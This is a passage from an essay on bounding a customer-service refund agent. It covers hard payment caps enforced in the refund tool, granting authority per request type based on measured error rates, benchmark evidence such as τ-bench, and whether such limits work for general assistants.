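Ordinary software can check the delivery date, the login and the amount against the shop's records. The rule about injury, fraud and legal action depends on a person or a program reading the message correctly. The draft is therefore vague about the conversation, where many of the mistakes are likely to start, even though it is precise about the order.

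*Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) comes close to a method for writing such limits. It proposes a "domain interface" between an AI system and its operational domain. The interface states the technical, regulatory and institutional constraints in a form the system can use, and designers would use the same constraints to guide, restrict and evaluate the system. The paper's cases show how to make such conditions explicit. Whether an agent keeps to them is a separate question, which the benchmark *GuideBench* (2025) addresses by testing how well agents follow guidelines for a particular domain.

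An older test, Yao and colleagues' τ-bench (2024), is closer to the shop's problem. It gives an agent a written policy, tools for looking up and changing orders, and a customer simulated by a language model. It then compares the resulting database with the correct final state, so a polite conversation that ends in the wrong refund counts as a failure. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the retail and airline tasks overall. Its chance of completing the same retail task in all eight attempts was below 25%. Current models do much better, but the method is still useful because it tests the whole application, including its policy and tools, and measures consistency.

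### Limits on what the agent can do

The shop can also limit the agent's actions rather than the messages. The agent can send a payment only through the shop's refund tool, so ordinary code in that tool can reject any payment above the limit, regardless of the customer's message or the model's output. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) examines such rules, calling them "symbolic guardrails".

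The limit still needs careful wording. Suppose an order contains three lamps at €80 each. A limit of €100 per payment would let the agent refund all three one at a time, €240 in total, whereas a limit of €100 per order would send the case to staff after the first lamp. If $P$ is the price of the order, $F$ the amount already refunded and $a$ the new refund, the stricter rule is

$$F + a \le \min(100,\, P)$$

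A programmer can test this rule just below, at and just above the limit in an afternoon. The result holds for any mix of messages, even if the shop replaces the model. The simple controller in Sha's Simplex architecture has a similar advantage. Detecting an exit is also easy, because every payment the agent attempts goes through the tool.

The limits also cap losses. With 400 single-order requests a day, the agent could wrongly pay out at most €40,000. If genuine refunds normally come to about €10,000 a day, the shop could add a daily limit of €15,000. That would lower the maximum loss, but after Christmas genuine refunds might double to €20,000, and customers would have to wait for staff.

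The agent can stay below every loss limit and still make wrong decisions, such as refusing €20 to someone who is entitled to it. It can also do harm through what it tells people, which a limit on payments would not prevent. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the airline's website chatbot had wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip.

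Action limits also become harder to write as tools become more general. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* classifies Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as general-purpose because it can edit files, run commands and use the internet. A command line can run almost any program, so a complete list of permitted actions would be about as hard to write as a complete list of permitted messages. The owner can still limit the agent's resources, for instance by giving it access to only one folder and a copy of the database, and withholding payment details.

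### Limits by type of task

The third option is to divide the work into types, measure how often the agent gets each one right, and grant authority only where the evidence is good enough. Suppose the shop accepts an error rate of up to 1%. Staff grade the agent's decisions on past cases, with these results:

| Type of request | Cases | Errors | 95% upper bound on error rate | What the agent may do |
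| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parcel never dispatched | 600 | 0 | 0.5% | Decide alone |
| Wrong item sent | 600 | 1 | 0.8% | Decide alone |
| Damage shown in a photograph | 600 | 12 | 3.2% | Draft a decision for staff |
| Injury or safety complaint | 20 | 0 | 14% | Pass the case to staff |

The agent made no mistakes on the 20 safety complaints, but that is far too few cases to justify giving it any authority. The cases also have to differ from one another. Running 150 cases four times each shows whether the agent is consistent, but it does not provide the same evidence as 600 different cases.

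This approach suits a model whose errors are intermittent, because it sets a rate for each type and does not need a sharp boundary between right and wrong. It also supplies the separate rates $r_i$ that the shop needs to recalculate its overall risk when the mix of requests changes. However, the types are hard to define. Kelly and colleagues began with five broad areas and found that a single question often mixed several skills, so they divided the areas into 23 narrower abilities, 20 of which appear in the final exam. Some of these have very few questions. General arithmetic has 12, in three families. Even if those 12 were a random sample of independent questions, a perfect score would leave an upper bound of about 22% on the error rate. The exam is useful for revealing inconsistency, but it has too few arithmetic questions to justify licensing a model for arithmetic.

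A limit stated by request type also depends on classifying each new request correctly. If the agent files the leaking kettle under "wrong item sent", the 0.8% bound doesn't apply, because the shop measured it on actual wrong-item cases. This is an undetected exit, and the shop can estimate how often such exits happen only by having staff check a random sample of the agent's classifications.

An organization has to repeat its tests each time it adopts a new model, although it can reuse the test cases if nobody has tuned the new model on them. It may have to do this every few months. The five models that Kelly and colleagues used to select questions in May and June 2026 included GPT-5.5, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score.

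### Narrow jobs and open-ended ones

The best argument that such limits are workable is that deployments are much narrower than models. The refund agent's model may be able to discuss Portuguese poetry, but the shop does not need to validate that. Most messages will be about orders, and the shop can check its records to see how common each type is. Testing is also quick. By the rule of three, 300 varied cases without an error are enough to show an error rate below 1%, and an agent can work through them overnight, whereas the shuttle needed about a million hours to support a far stricter claim.

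The fallback is also easier for a refund agent than for a self-driving car, which can block an ambulance when it stops. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that an agent doing high-stakes work ask for clarification or abstain rather than risk a confident error. A refund agent can do either, because most refunds can wait until morning.

Sceptics can reply that the job is less narrow than it seems, because the shop chose it but customers can type anything into the text box. Past records also come from conversations with human staff, and people may write differently when they know they are dealing with a machine. Because errors are intermittent, the agent may still mishandle a case in service that it handled correctly in testing.

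The sceptics' case is stronger for general assistants, which companies sell because they will attempt almost anything. A short list of validated tasks would remove much of what customers pay for. Long tasks make matters worse. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and it neither repeats nor corrects a mistake, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

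This is too pessimistic as a forecast because agents often notice and correct their mistakes. But it does show why a good score on single steps is not enough to decide whether an agent should carry out a long task alone.

The sceptics seem right that a general assistant's limits can't be stated as a range of inputs, since nobody has a usable list of attributes for everything people might ask. They are less convincing about the refund agent, where the shop can enforce payment limits exactly and measure the rest well enough for low stakes. An intermediate option is to let a general assistant read and draft freely but require approval before it sends a message, deletes a file or spends money. The assistant is then authorised to do much less on its own than it is able to do. These limits don't protect someone who acts on a wrong answer, so the company still needs evidence about the quality of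 the answers wherever people are likely to rely on them without checking.
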